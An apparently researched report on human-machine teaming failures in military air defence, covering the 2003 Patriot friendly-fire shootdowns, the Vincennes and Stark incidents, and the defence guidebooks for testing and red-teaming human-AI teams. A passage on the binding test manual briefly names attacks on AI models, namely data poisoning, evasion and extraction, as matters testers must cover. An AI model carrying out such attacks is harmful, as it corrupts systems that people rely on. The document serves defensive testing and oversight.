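### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

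Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires interceptor missiles at those it identifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

Hawley, who worked on Patriot from the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, among friendly aircraft, where mistakes are more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using automatic mode. The Army changed its practice in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step of an engagement. Hawley believes Patriot's apparent success in that war made the Army complacent.

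In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged the missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas, and none caused damage or deaths. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

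The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the radar display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew queried the track using IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no answer. They had about a minute to decide, the track met all the criteria for a hostile missile, and they fired. The interceptor killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

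The board of inquiry found that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. A second, unencrypted IFF mode might have identified the aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. Patriot's criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world and were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

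US Central Command's own investigation attributed the misidentification to the failure of the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but it counted those rules among eight contributory factors, along with Patriot's firing doctrine, training and classification criteria.

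Hawley writes that after the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This step was meant to give commanders a second look.

On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an account of Central Command's findings, says that two batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to their command centre. The centre's tactical director gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare to fire, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor steered towards the expected target with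 its own seeker, found no missile, and hit a US Navy F/A-18. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because, in its view, there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this reasoning hindsight bias. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, Washington Post).

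### What the crews did and what others had decided

Most of the conditions that led to the two shootdowns were in place before anyone in a Patriot unit had to make a decision:

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Queried the track, got no reply and fired | Ordered launchers to ready, without apparently intending to fire |
| Design | Broad criteria that fitted a descending jet | A ready launcher in automatic mode fires without a further order |
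| Doctrine | React quickly and engage early | Stay in automatic mode, with standby as the brake |
| Training | Generic threats, with little on false alarms | Rote drills, with little practice in judgement |
| Equipment | Faulty aircraft IFF, missing codes, poor communications | Interference that created a false track |

The Tornado is the only clear case of operators following a machine's wrong classification. Even that crew checked for an IFF reply before firing, but Patriot's software had already used the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the check was not independent. A red team should ask whether each human check uses independent information and, if so, whether the operator can get it in time.

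The F/A-18 shootdown fits the usual account of automation bias less well. The tactical director apparently had a faulty mental model of the system and misunderstood what an order would make it do. Over-trust was clearer higher up, among the commanders who kept Patriot in automatic mode after it had contributed to one fatal mistake.

The crews also had little chance to develop calibrated trust. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers never fully fixed the problem, and the warnings weren't included in operator training or procedures. Patriot units had a culture of "trusting the system without question", and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such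 a limited standard".

According to a 2003 Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot control officers had spent twelve years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

Hawley had reason to emphasise these causes because he had warned the Army about automatic operation in an unpublished 1992 paper. But official bodies reached similar conclusions. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles.

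Those numbers also help explain why a system can seem reliable and still be dangerous to trust. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000. But Hawley counts only 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, so 18% of their engagements destroyed a friendly aircraft. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know how often a track that looks like a missile is one, which depends on the number of friendly aircraft in the sky as well as the accuracy of the software. When friendly aircraft outnumber enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, even a very low rate of misclassification can mean that a large share of apparent missiles are friendly aircraft.

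The operators' behaviour did make a difference. Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" as well as their trust in automation, and the British board thought a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado. But the crew believed a missile was coming at them, so waiting would have seemed dangerous, and the Army had taught them to fire early. Firing was a reasonable choice given what they believed and the minute they had. The Army had given them a mistaken view of *p*, the chance that the machine was wrong.

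*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) looks for earlier causes in how armed forces buy and develop software. Besides Patriot, it discusses the destroyer USS John McCain, which collided with an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Navy's own review noted that designers tended to add automation without considering its effect on operators used to older equipment.

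### Patriot and Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job at sea as Patriot on land. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, can identify threats automatically, and have a mode in which they fire unless a person intervenes. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare them to show how organisations can get different behaviour from similar machines.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the US Army's approach to its Patriot air defence system as a bias towards the system, and the Navy's approach to Aegis as a bias towards the human. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors take part in identifying a track, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might not be working properly and told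 crews to get as many air units as possible to investigate a contact that didn't reply.

The Navy's approach didn't prevent a worse disaster. In July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, and killed nearly 300 people. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. They were fighting Iranian ships at the time and had warnings of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

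The comparison supports the idea that doctrine and training can shape how much people rely on a machine. It is much weaker evidence about which approach is safer, because it relies on a handful of accidents, with no count of how often each service's crews got difficult identifications right. The Navy manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes shootdown, so it can't show how the Navy had trained that crew. Under the same manual, crews had to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct IFF reply came. A Patriot crew that followed this instruction would also have fired at the Tornado.

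Accounts also differ on how well Aegis performed. Ding includes the Vincennes among the accidents partly explained by how software was acquired and developed, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the machine worked and the crew failed. A system can compute the right answer but present it in a way that a frightened crew misreads.

An organisation can also overcorrect after finding that its people trust a machine too much. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, stopped them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that getting approval was often impractical against ballistic missiles because they arrive so quickly. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction would have done. To test for this kind of failure, or for the one aboard the Vincennes, a red team has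 to give operators correct outputs that they have some reason to doubt, as well as wrong ones.

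## In what other ways do human-machine teams fail?

An operator who rejects a correct label can do as much harm as one who accepts a wrong label, and some teams fail for reasons that have little to do with trust. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley proposed four terms that cover most of these failures. Use is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, as in the over-trust behind the Patriot shootdowns. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse happens when designers and managers automate a task without enough thought for the operators, who are left to do whatever the machine does not. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

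Applied to the operator and the classifier from the truck example, the scheme sorts the remaining failures like this:

| Failure | Example | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Under-trust | After a morning of false alarms, the operator rejects a correct "launcher" label | Disuse |
| Wrong mental model | The operator thinks every label means the classifier is sure | Misuse here, disuse if the operator underrates the machine |
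| Unknown limits | The operator doesn't know that the classifier has never processed pictures of snow | Usually misuse |
| Lost awareness | The video has frozen, but the operator keeps approving labels | Misuse |
| Unclear handover | The classifier stops labelling, and nobody realises that a person must now search the picture | Abuse |
| Overload | Labels arrive faster than anyone can check them | Abuse |
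| Skill fade | After a year of approving labels, the operator can no longer recognise a launcher unaided | Abuse |
| Team effects | Two operators each assume that the other has checked the label | Abuse, if managers set up the checks badly |

Abuse has the most entries because operators rarely set their own workload, write the handover procedure or decide how often they practise. An investigator who records such a failure as operator error will probably recommend more training, and the next operator will face the same conditions. The scheme fits team effects least well because it mainly describes a person's decision whether to rely on a machine.

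### Disuse

False alarms are a common cause of disuse. Parasuraman and Riley point out that designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a helicopter's missile warner makes 1,000 checks for every real launch. It catches 99% of launches and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other checks. The crew will hear about 21 alarms per launch, 20 of them false. A stricter setting might cut the false alarms to two per launch, and crews would take the warner more seriously, but it might also miss one launch in five.

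People also reject machines that have performed well. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes experiments in which students viewed about 200 photographs of terrain for three quarters of a second each. About half the photographs contained a soldier, often camouflaged. After deciding whether a soldier was present, the students saw the answer from a program that looked for signs of a person. At the end, they could earn 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision in ten random trials, and had to choose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the program's. Of the students who had learned that the program was far more accurate than they were, 81% still chose their own decisions.

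Disuse may also have played a part in May 1987, when two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx, a radar-controlled gun designed to destroy missiles at close range. Its captain, Glenn Brindel, said he had kept the gun in manual mode and could not switch it to automatic in time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile*. The newspaper's *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reported that a Navy investigation blamed serious command deficiencies and concluded that the combat system could have defended the ship if the crew had used it properly. But manual mode can be a sensible precaution near friendly and neutral aircraft, rather than a sign of distrust, if someone can change modes quickly enough.

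### Wrong mental models and unknown limits

The Pentagon's April 2024 test framework includes a hypothetical classifier that always gives its "best guess". Such a classifier can't flag an unfamiliar object, so one trained on ten kinds of vehicle will label a combine harvester as one of those ten. An operator who takes the label "rocket launcher" to mean that the machine has recognised a launcher has the wrong mental model, because the label only means that the object looked more like a launcher than like the other nine. The Patriot director who ordered launchers to ready status in 2003 apparently made a similar mistake about a firing mode.

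An operator can also understand how a machine works without knowing where it stops working. Another of the framework's invented examples is a helicopter threat warner used in forest. If trees hide launches from its sensors, the lack of a warning is less reassuring there than over open ground. If the trees set off false alarms, the crew may switch the warner off and forget to turn it back on when they leave the forest. Another example is a driving system that its users take into mountains. Watching such a system drive well on flat roads for a month gives them no evidence of how it handles hairpin bends.

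These limits can also change. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a study for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, warns of concept drift, in which the relationship between a system's inputs and the right outputs changes. One of its examples is a system that looks for targets in a new region after training on older images of another. An opponent can cause drift on purpose, for example by starting to mount its launchers on civilian trucks. What the classifier learned about harmless trucks is then out of date, even though the software hasn't changed.

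### Losing track, and handing over

Situation awareness means noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. People who only supervise a machine tend to lose this awareness because they are no longer working out what is happening for themselves, and they perform worse when they suddenly have to step in. They also need to know the state of the machine, including its mode and any faults.

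On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg misidentified a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and shot it down, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The data network linking the ships and jets had suffered outages for weeks. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system had also had faults, and the strike group had done little about them, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reports that the ship's combat information centre changed shifts while the jets were returning to their carrier. The new operators didn't know that the IFF system was malfunctioning, so they lacked one reason to doubt what it showed about friendly aircraft.

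That handover was between people, and it was only one of the causes. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown and a near miss to many problems, some of them systemic. Handing control from a machine to a person carries a similar risk. When the driving system in the mountains reaches a bend it can't manage, the driver has seconds to notice that they are now in charge, take in the road and steer. On the Stark, control would have had to pass from a person to a machine, and the captain said there was no time.

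### Overload and skill fade

If a proper check takes 30 seconds and a label arrives every 20 seconds, an operator who does nothing else can check at most two labels in three. A second classifier would increase the number of labels but not the number the operator can check. The long lists of options in the Air Force's DASH trials created a similar problem. The National Academies' committee adds that machines that fail in unfamiliar conditions can create new tasks for people at short notice. Operators may also have to watch for signs that someone is deceiving the machine.

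Skill fade develops more slowly. People get worse at tasks they stop doing, and a more reliable machine gives them less practice for when it fails. Patriot control officers had lost some of their air-tracking skills in this way before the 2003 war. Operators who lose a skill probably also become worse at judging the machine that now does the task, as the bird and hotel-review tasks suggest. A short exercise with recently trained operators will probably miss this slow decline.

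### Effects of several people and machines

Some failures appear only when several people and machines work together. Suppose two operators each miss 20% of wrong labels. If they check independently, only 4% of wrong labels will get past both. If the second approves whatever the first has approved, 20% will get past both, although the log will show two signatures. Measuring each operator alone would not reveal the difference.

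Connected machines can produce similar effects. On the USS Vincennes in 1988, an airliner first appeared as track 4474 and later as 4131. Two minutes before the ship fired at 4131, one operator called up 4474 and got an aircraft 110 nautical miles away. Each number may be correct at the time, but a person who remembers the old one can read the height and speed of the wrong aircraft. But the official investigation ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link, and the best-documented errors aboard the ship came from people.

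### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civil and military aircraft. The ship shot down the airliner about seven minutes after detecting it on radar, killing all 290 people aboard.

Aegis, the ship's combat system, had recorded the flight. Fogarty (1988), in *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, compared the recordings with the crew's reports and memories:

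| | Recorded data | Crew's reports and memories |
|---|---|---|
| IFF code | Only a code of a type that any aircraft can send | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude at launch | 12,950 feet and climbing | Several operators remembered between 6,000 and 10,000 feet, and some reported a descent |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | One operator remembered 445 knots |
| Course | Inside its assigned airway | Apparently moving into an attack position |

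The military code probably came from a different aircraft. An identification supervisor selected the airliner on a display as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The supervisor's IFF indicator didn't follow the selected aircraft, so it kept querying the area around the airfield until someone moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. The main system never attached the code to the airliner, but the supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the ship's large screens.

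Reports of the airliner's altitude were correct until it was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who passed track information to the rest of the team, began to report wrongly that it was descending. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts data to fit what they already expect. Fogarty also offers a simpler explanation. The coordinator may have confused altitude with range, or called out only ranges, which colleagues took for altitudes. The range of an approaching aircraft always falls, so either mistake would have made the airliner seem to be descending.

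The large screens couldn't show altitude in real time, but a small readout at each console did, so checking would have taken only a glance. The officer advising Captain Will Rogers on air threats didn't look at the readout directly in front of him before passing on the report of a descent. He told investigators he had "no reason to doubt" his colleagues. Three other members of the team supported the coordinator's report, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that view independently.

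Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. He was also directing the fight with the gunboats, and one of the ship's guns had jammed. An officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it. The commanding officer of the nearby frigate USS Sides noted that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. Two of the frigate's crew thought it was carrying pilgrims to Mecca and remembered reporting this, but their tactical action officer didn't remember hearing it.

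The senior officers reviewing the case disagreed about how much these errors mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, wrote that the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe argued that neither the F-14 label nor the false descent was critical, because an unidentified aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield and ignoring warnings. Crowe is right that the correct data would not have proved the aircraft harmless. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, so Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita go too far in claiming that it had correctly identified a civilian one. But Fogarty also calls altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, which makes it hard to believe that the false descent mattered so little. All three were serving US officers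 judging their own forces, and Fogarty recommended no disciplinary action.

The crew trusted one another's spoken reports more than the numbers on their consoles, and the displays made those numbers easy to overlook, so it would be misleading to call this case over-trust in a machine. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and an IFF indicator that follows the selected aircraft. He also suggested exercises in which some drones imitate airliners. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays.

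### Why remedies conflict

A remedy for one failure can cause another. After the attack on the Stark, whose crew had defended it too late, US commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement, which made clear that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Fourteen months after the attack, the Vincennes fired at an airliner. The new rules alone didn't cause this, but Fogarty lists the attack on the Stark among the reasons for Rogers's decision to fire.

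Warnings about a machine's mistakes have a similar drawback. Telling operators that the classifier mislabels trucks under trees should reduce over-trust in woodland, but it may lead them to reject correct labels there or stop using the classifier in the desert. Dzindolet and colleagues report that publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore an alarm that has been wrong before. The same publicity could make people complacent about an alarm they already trust.

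Asking operators to decide before they see a machine's answer may reduce automation bias but increase disuse. In another version of the camouflage experiment, students saw the program's verdict before they answered. They made errors on 27% of the trials in which the program was wrong and 13% of those in which it was right, which Dzindolet and colleagues interpret as more misuse than disuse. The students who answered first and later rejected the better program showed the opposite pattern. The comparison is imperfect, because the researchers measured misuse trial by trial but disuse through a single choice about payment.

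More information can help an operator spot errors, but it also gives the operator more to read. Crowe wanted vital data on the Vincennes's large screens and also wanted the captain to be able to separate crucial information from the rest, which gets harder with each item added. Giving more work to the machine would reduce the load, but it would also give people less practice. Improving an alarm can also make the team perform worse. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, who found that the alarm setting that worked best for the machine alone did not work best for the machine and its operator together.

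### What the National Academies found unknown

In the National Academies' study, first released in 2021, an eleven-member committee concluded from 30 years of research that people have great difficulty monitoring complex automation. The committee expected this problem to remain as AI becomes more capable. Mica Endsley, a researcher on situation awareness, chaired the committee, and its members included Nancy Cooke and Christopher Miller, who defended the word "teammate" in the 2023 discussion.

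The committee judges that a human-AI team will do better than its members working alone only if the people in it can understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions with its output, and control it in time. The Vincennes crew had good data but failed to make an accurate decision with it.

The committee found little research on how to design or test a team at or beyond the limits of its AI's competence. It asked how to map the limits of both people and machines, what new tasks unreliable AI would create, and how time pressure would affect decisions made with different kinds of AI. It also found that the Pentagon had no system for regularly checking fielded AI for drift, or for telling operators how well a model suited their current problem. One promising method came from Gorman and colleagues, who disturb a simulated team and measure how its people and machines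 behave before, during and after the disturbance. The committee wanted more research to validate such methods.

Later work has answered part of this. An armed force can't assume that a team will do better than its better member would alone, given the averages that Vaccaro and colleagues found. The minefield simulation by Singh and Szajnfarber suggests that much depends on the person's role.

Researchers have made less progress on testing teams at the limits of their machines. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a follow-up for the Air Force, still listed human-AI teaming as an area needing more emphasis. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) argues that traditional human-factors tests need adapting for AI that requires monitoring after deployment. The Department of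 Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, calls it critical to test calibrated trust, human-machine teaming and emergent behaviour, which appears only when the parts of a system interact.

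## What do the defence guidebooks ask testers to do?

No defence body appears to have published a guidebook solely on red-teaming human-machine teams, so testers who want to know whether an operator would catch a wrong label have to assemble a method from two kinds of document. Red-teaming handbooks explain how to challenge a plan or a belief, but they cover human judgement in general. Guides to teaming and testing set out what a team needs and what testers should evaluate. When these guides discuss adversaries, they mostly cover attacks on the machine.

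The red-teaming handbooks come from the UK Ministry of Defence and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The oldest of the other guides, *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018), is for engineers who design human-machine teaming systems. Five of its six authors worked at MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, and the sixth worked at the Air Force Research Laboratory. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published its test framework in April 2024. Three more documents come from the Pentagon's testing offices: the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025).

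Only the manual is binding. Instructions and manuals set out what test organisations have to do, while guidebooks describe in detail how practitioners can do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre.

| Document | Status | Intended readers | On human-machine teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) | Advisory | Anyone in defence who solves problems or makes decisions | Not its subject |
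| Defence Science and Technology Group, handbook on non-traditional red teaming | Advisory | People analysing a problem or carrying out an evaluation | Not its subject |
| McDermott and colleagues (2018) | Advisory, and not government policy | Systems engineers and people who write requirements | Requirements that designers can adapt to their own system |
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, test framework (April 2024) | Advisory | Testers of AI-enabled systems | 13 concepts, with teaming metrics from the Institute for Defense Analyses |
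| Department of Defense, Manual 5000.101 (December 2024) | Binding | Programme managers and operational test organisations | Every test strategy must include a plan for evaluating teaming |
| Department of Defense, guidebook on AI-enabled systems (February 2025) | Advisory | Developmental testers | Test teaming and calibrated trust during development |
| Department of Defense, guidebook on autonomous systems (September 2025) | Advisory | Government test teams, and industry | A chapter section on the difficulties and another on methods |

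### What the red-teaming handbooks offer

The British handbook has two parts. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the first is for individuals and teams at every level of an organisation, and the second is for organisations considering a formal red team, permanent or temporary.

A staff officer could apply one of the "red team mindset" techniques to a human-machine team in a few minutes, for instance by asking what the operator would see if the classifier were wrong. If the screen would look the same, the officer has found a problem without running an exercise. But to learn how often operators miss errors they could have seen, the officer would have to observe them doing the job at its normal pace.

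The handbook's stated aim is to correct people's thinking before faulty judgements are "cemented in the minds of key decision-makers". For a human-machine team, the judgement that most needs early challenge is that the operator will act as a safeguard. Once commanders have approved a classifier because a person checks its labels, any evidence that the person doesn't check them also calls the approval into question, so the commanders have a reason to discount that evidence.

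British doctrine treats independence as part of the definition of red teaming, but it isn't obvious who is independent of a human-machine team. The supplier's engineers have a stake in the software, though not in how well the operators perform. The unit's instructors may not care who wins the contract, but they trained the people under test. Operators from another unit have less at stake in the software or the operators' performance, but they may have picked up the same habits.

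The 2021 text is the third edition. The UK Ministry of Defence advertised the handbook again in April 2026, with the same definition of red teaming but no edition number, so this could be the 2021 text or a revision.

The Australian handbook encourages readers to fit the scale and complexity of red teaming to their needs, and draws its methods from fields including operations research, the human sciences and systems engineering. It also applies structured techniques to the red team's own biases. The Defence Science and Technology Group is right to include this, because people looking for complacency tend to find it. For example, if an operator approves a wrong label after 25 seconds, an observer who expects complacency may record a failure to check, even though the operator did check and the trees hid the evidence.

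### What the binding manual requires

Manual 5000.101 took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions, and live fire testing, which measures how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. Its definition of an AI-enabled system includes any software that uses AI even in part, so the manual would cover the classifier in the truck example if the Pentagon bought it through its normal acquisition system.

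The test strategy for each system must include a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers also have to evaluate how the AI model interacts with the human-machine team, not just with the other components. The manual then lists what the evaluation of "human-machine integration" should cover. Several items on the list would be useful to a red team:

| Item in the manual | How a red team could apply it to the classifier |
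|---|---|
| The tasks of the system, including the human, and what might prevent it from achieving its goals | List the ways a wrong label could reach the strike planners |
| Whether the user can predict and interpret the system's actions, including outside its expected performance | Ask operators which vehicles it will mislabel in snow, then show them |
| Whether the user can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it | Plant a wrong label and see what the operator does |
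| Whether confidence exists between the user and the system | Compare the operator's confidence in woodland with the classifier's accuracy there |
| The instructions and resources that users receive | Check whether the operating instructions mention trees |

The requirement to assess whether users recognise unexpected behaviour comes closest to a test for complacency. The item on confidence is much weaker because it covers only whether confidence exists, not whether it is justified. An operator who approves every label would do well on it. The entry on workload is ambiguous because it defines workload as how much work the system can handle, so a tester could meet that definition by timing the software without measuring the strain on the operator.

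The manual sets no pass mark for any of these items and doesn't tell testers to plant errors. A programme could probably satisfy the wording with interviews and a review of the interface, though a demanding test organisation could use it to justify a full exercise with planted errors. How thorough the testing is therefore depends heavily on who reads the strategy and how much they know about operators. The manual requires the test planning group to include experts in AI, learning models and data, but not a specialist in human factors.

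Its rules on independence concern data. Testers must keep an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the development data, and the developers may not see it, because a model that has already seen the test data can score well without having learned much. The dataset must also resemble real operations and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. A red team would be wise to hide its injects from both the supplier and the unit being tested. A supplier who knew which mistakes the testers planned to plant could adjust the software to flag them, and a unit that knew could rehearse its operators.

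Live fire testing must include attacks on the AI. The manual names data poisoning (corrupting the data that a model learns from or that testers use), evasion (deceiving the finished model), interrogation and extraction. It also tells testers to consider how AI enlarges the "attack surface" (the points where an opponent can interfere), and lists the data, the model and the sensors. The list omits the operator, although an opponent could also attack the team by setting off false alarms until the crew stopped looking.

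The manual addresses the National Academies' complaint about drift in fielded AI. Programmes now need a monitoring plan that identifies changes in the design or environment that may call for new tests, and test organisations must make it possible to detect data drift promptly. The manual includes automated alerts as an example of monitoring. Alerts that reach the operator as well as the engineers could also help the operator judge when to rely on the model.

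The manual, the only binding document of the group, does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The Department of Defense promises to update it when test procedures for these methods mature. Until then, it leaves out language models that draft plans for a headquarters, although mistakes in their fluent text may be harder to spot than a wrong label on a truck.

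### Guides written for designers and early testers

The guide by McDermott and colleagues draws on more than two decades of research into how people work with automation. Its main parts are a framework that organises the research, a method for engaging with users, and requirements that engineers can adapt. Its readers include people who write "user stories", short descriptions of what a user needs from software.

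A red team can treat such requirements as specific claims to disprove. Suppose a project requires that the operator be able to see how certain the classifier is. The designers will show that the display contains a percentage. The red team would test whether operators look at the percentage when four labels are waiting, and whether they know that 90% in the desert and 90% in woodland may mean different things. The guide is dated for this purpose because it came out in 2018, before language models were in wide use.

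The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's framework is aimed more directly at testers. Its 13 concepts give them a vocabulary for the human side of a test. Its invented cases, such as the classifier that always gives a best guess and the threat-warning system that fails in forests, could easily become exercise scenarios. The framework refers testers to the Institute for Defense Analyses, which published the three conditions for a team, for measures of teaming.

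The February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems covers developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building the system. The Department of Defense says that testing trust and teaming at this stage can avoid expensive rework, because the results can shape both the system and the concept of employment, the plan for how a force will use it. If early trials show that one operator can't check labels from three drones, the force can still change the staffing plan or slow the flow of labels. After delivery, it may not have the people or the money to make these changes.

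### What the autonomous systems guidebook recommends

The September 2025 guidebook is the most detailed of the group on method. It describes 15 challenges in testing autonomous systems, one of which is "human-autonomy teaming", and 29 methods for dealing with them. A matrix shows which methods help with which challenges, so a test planner can look up methods for a particular problem. The guidebook also describes each method's benefits, costs and limits.

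Its scope is narrower than the manual's because it covers only systems that act physically in the world, which excludes decision aids such as the classifier. It states that it "is not a directive", does not claim that its methods are sufficient, and says that frequent revision is expected.

The guidebook describes the Pentagon's models and measures for human-autonomy teaming as not yet comprehensive or mature. Current test strategies, it says, rely on single-use cases that don't account for people and machines working as partners, and there are few experienced operators or past battles to learn from. The guidebook also warns that questionnaires about users' opinions are not enough. That fits the drone experiment that Lyons and colleagues cite, in which participants' trust was a poor guide to what they did.

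The guidebook lists several risks of poor testing. One is a mismatch between what people expect of a system and what it can do, which leaves their trust in it poorly calibrated. Others are too much or too little human control, and a failure to understand how the machine and the person each fail. The guidebook says to expect more difficulty when a machine works with several people at once, when timing matters, when the machine has to explain itself in real time, and when it encounters people who have had no training with it.

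The recommended tests depend on whether the human is in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, testers should focus on whether the interface communicates the machine's recommendations well and lets the person make an informed decision. With a human on the loop, they should assess whether the machine can detect anomalies and raise an alert, and whether the person responds effectively. With a human out of the loop, they should verify that the machine acts reliably within its commander's intent.

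This division is sensible, but a test of how people respond to alerts covers only the faults that the machine detects. Errors of omission begin when no alert comes. An operator might respond perfectly to ten alerts in an exercise and still fail to notice that an uncrewed vehicle has drifted off its route without reporting a fault. Testers of on-the-loop systems therefore need some injects in which the machine is wrong and raises no alarm. Similarly, an interface can communicate a wrong recommendation very clearly.

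The guidebook also recommends that tests account for stress, workload and fatigue. It acknowledges that its teaming methods assume people behave predictably, which may not be true under stress. Red teams are most interested in stressful conditions, so a good result from a test without stress deserves little weight.

Another piece of advice could mislead testers of human-machine teams. To save money, the Department of Defense recommends running large batches of simulated tests first and keeping realistic ones for the most informative conditions. It suggests dropping cases where testers already know the AI will fail or easily succeed, because those cases provide little useful evidence.

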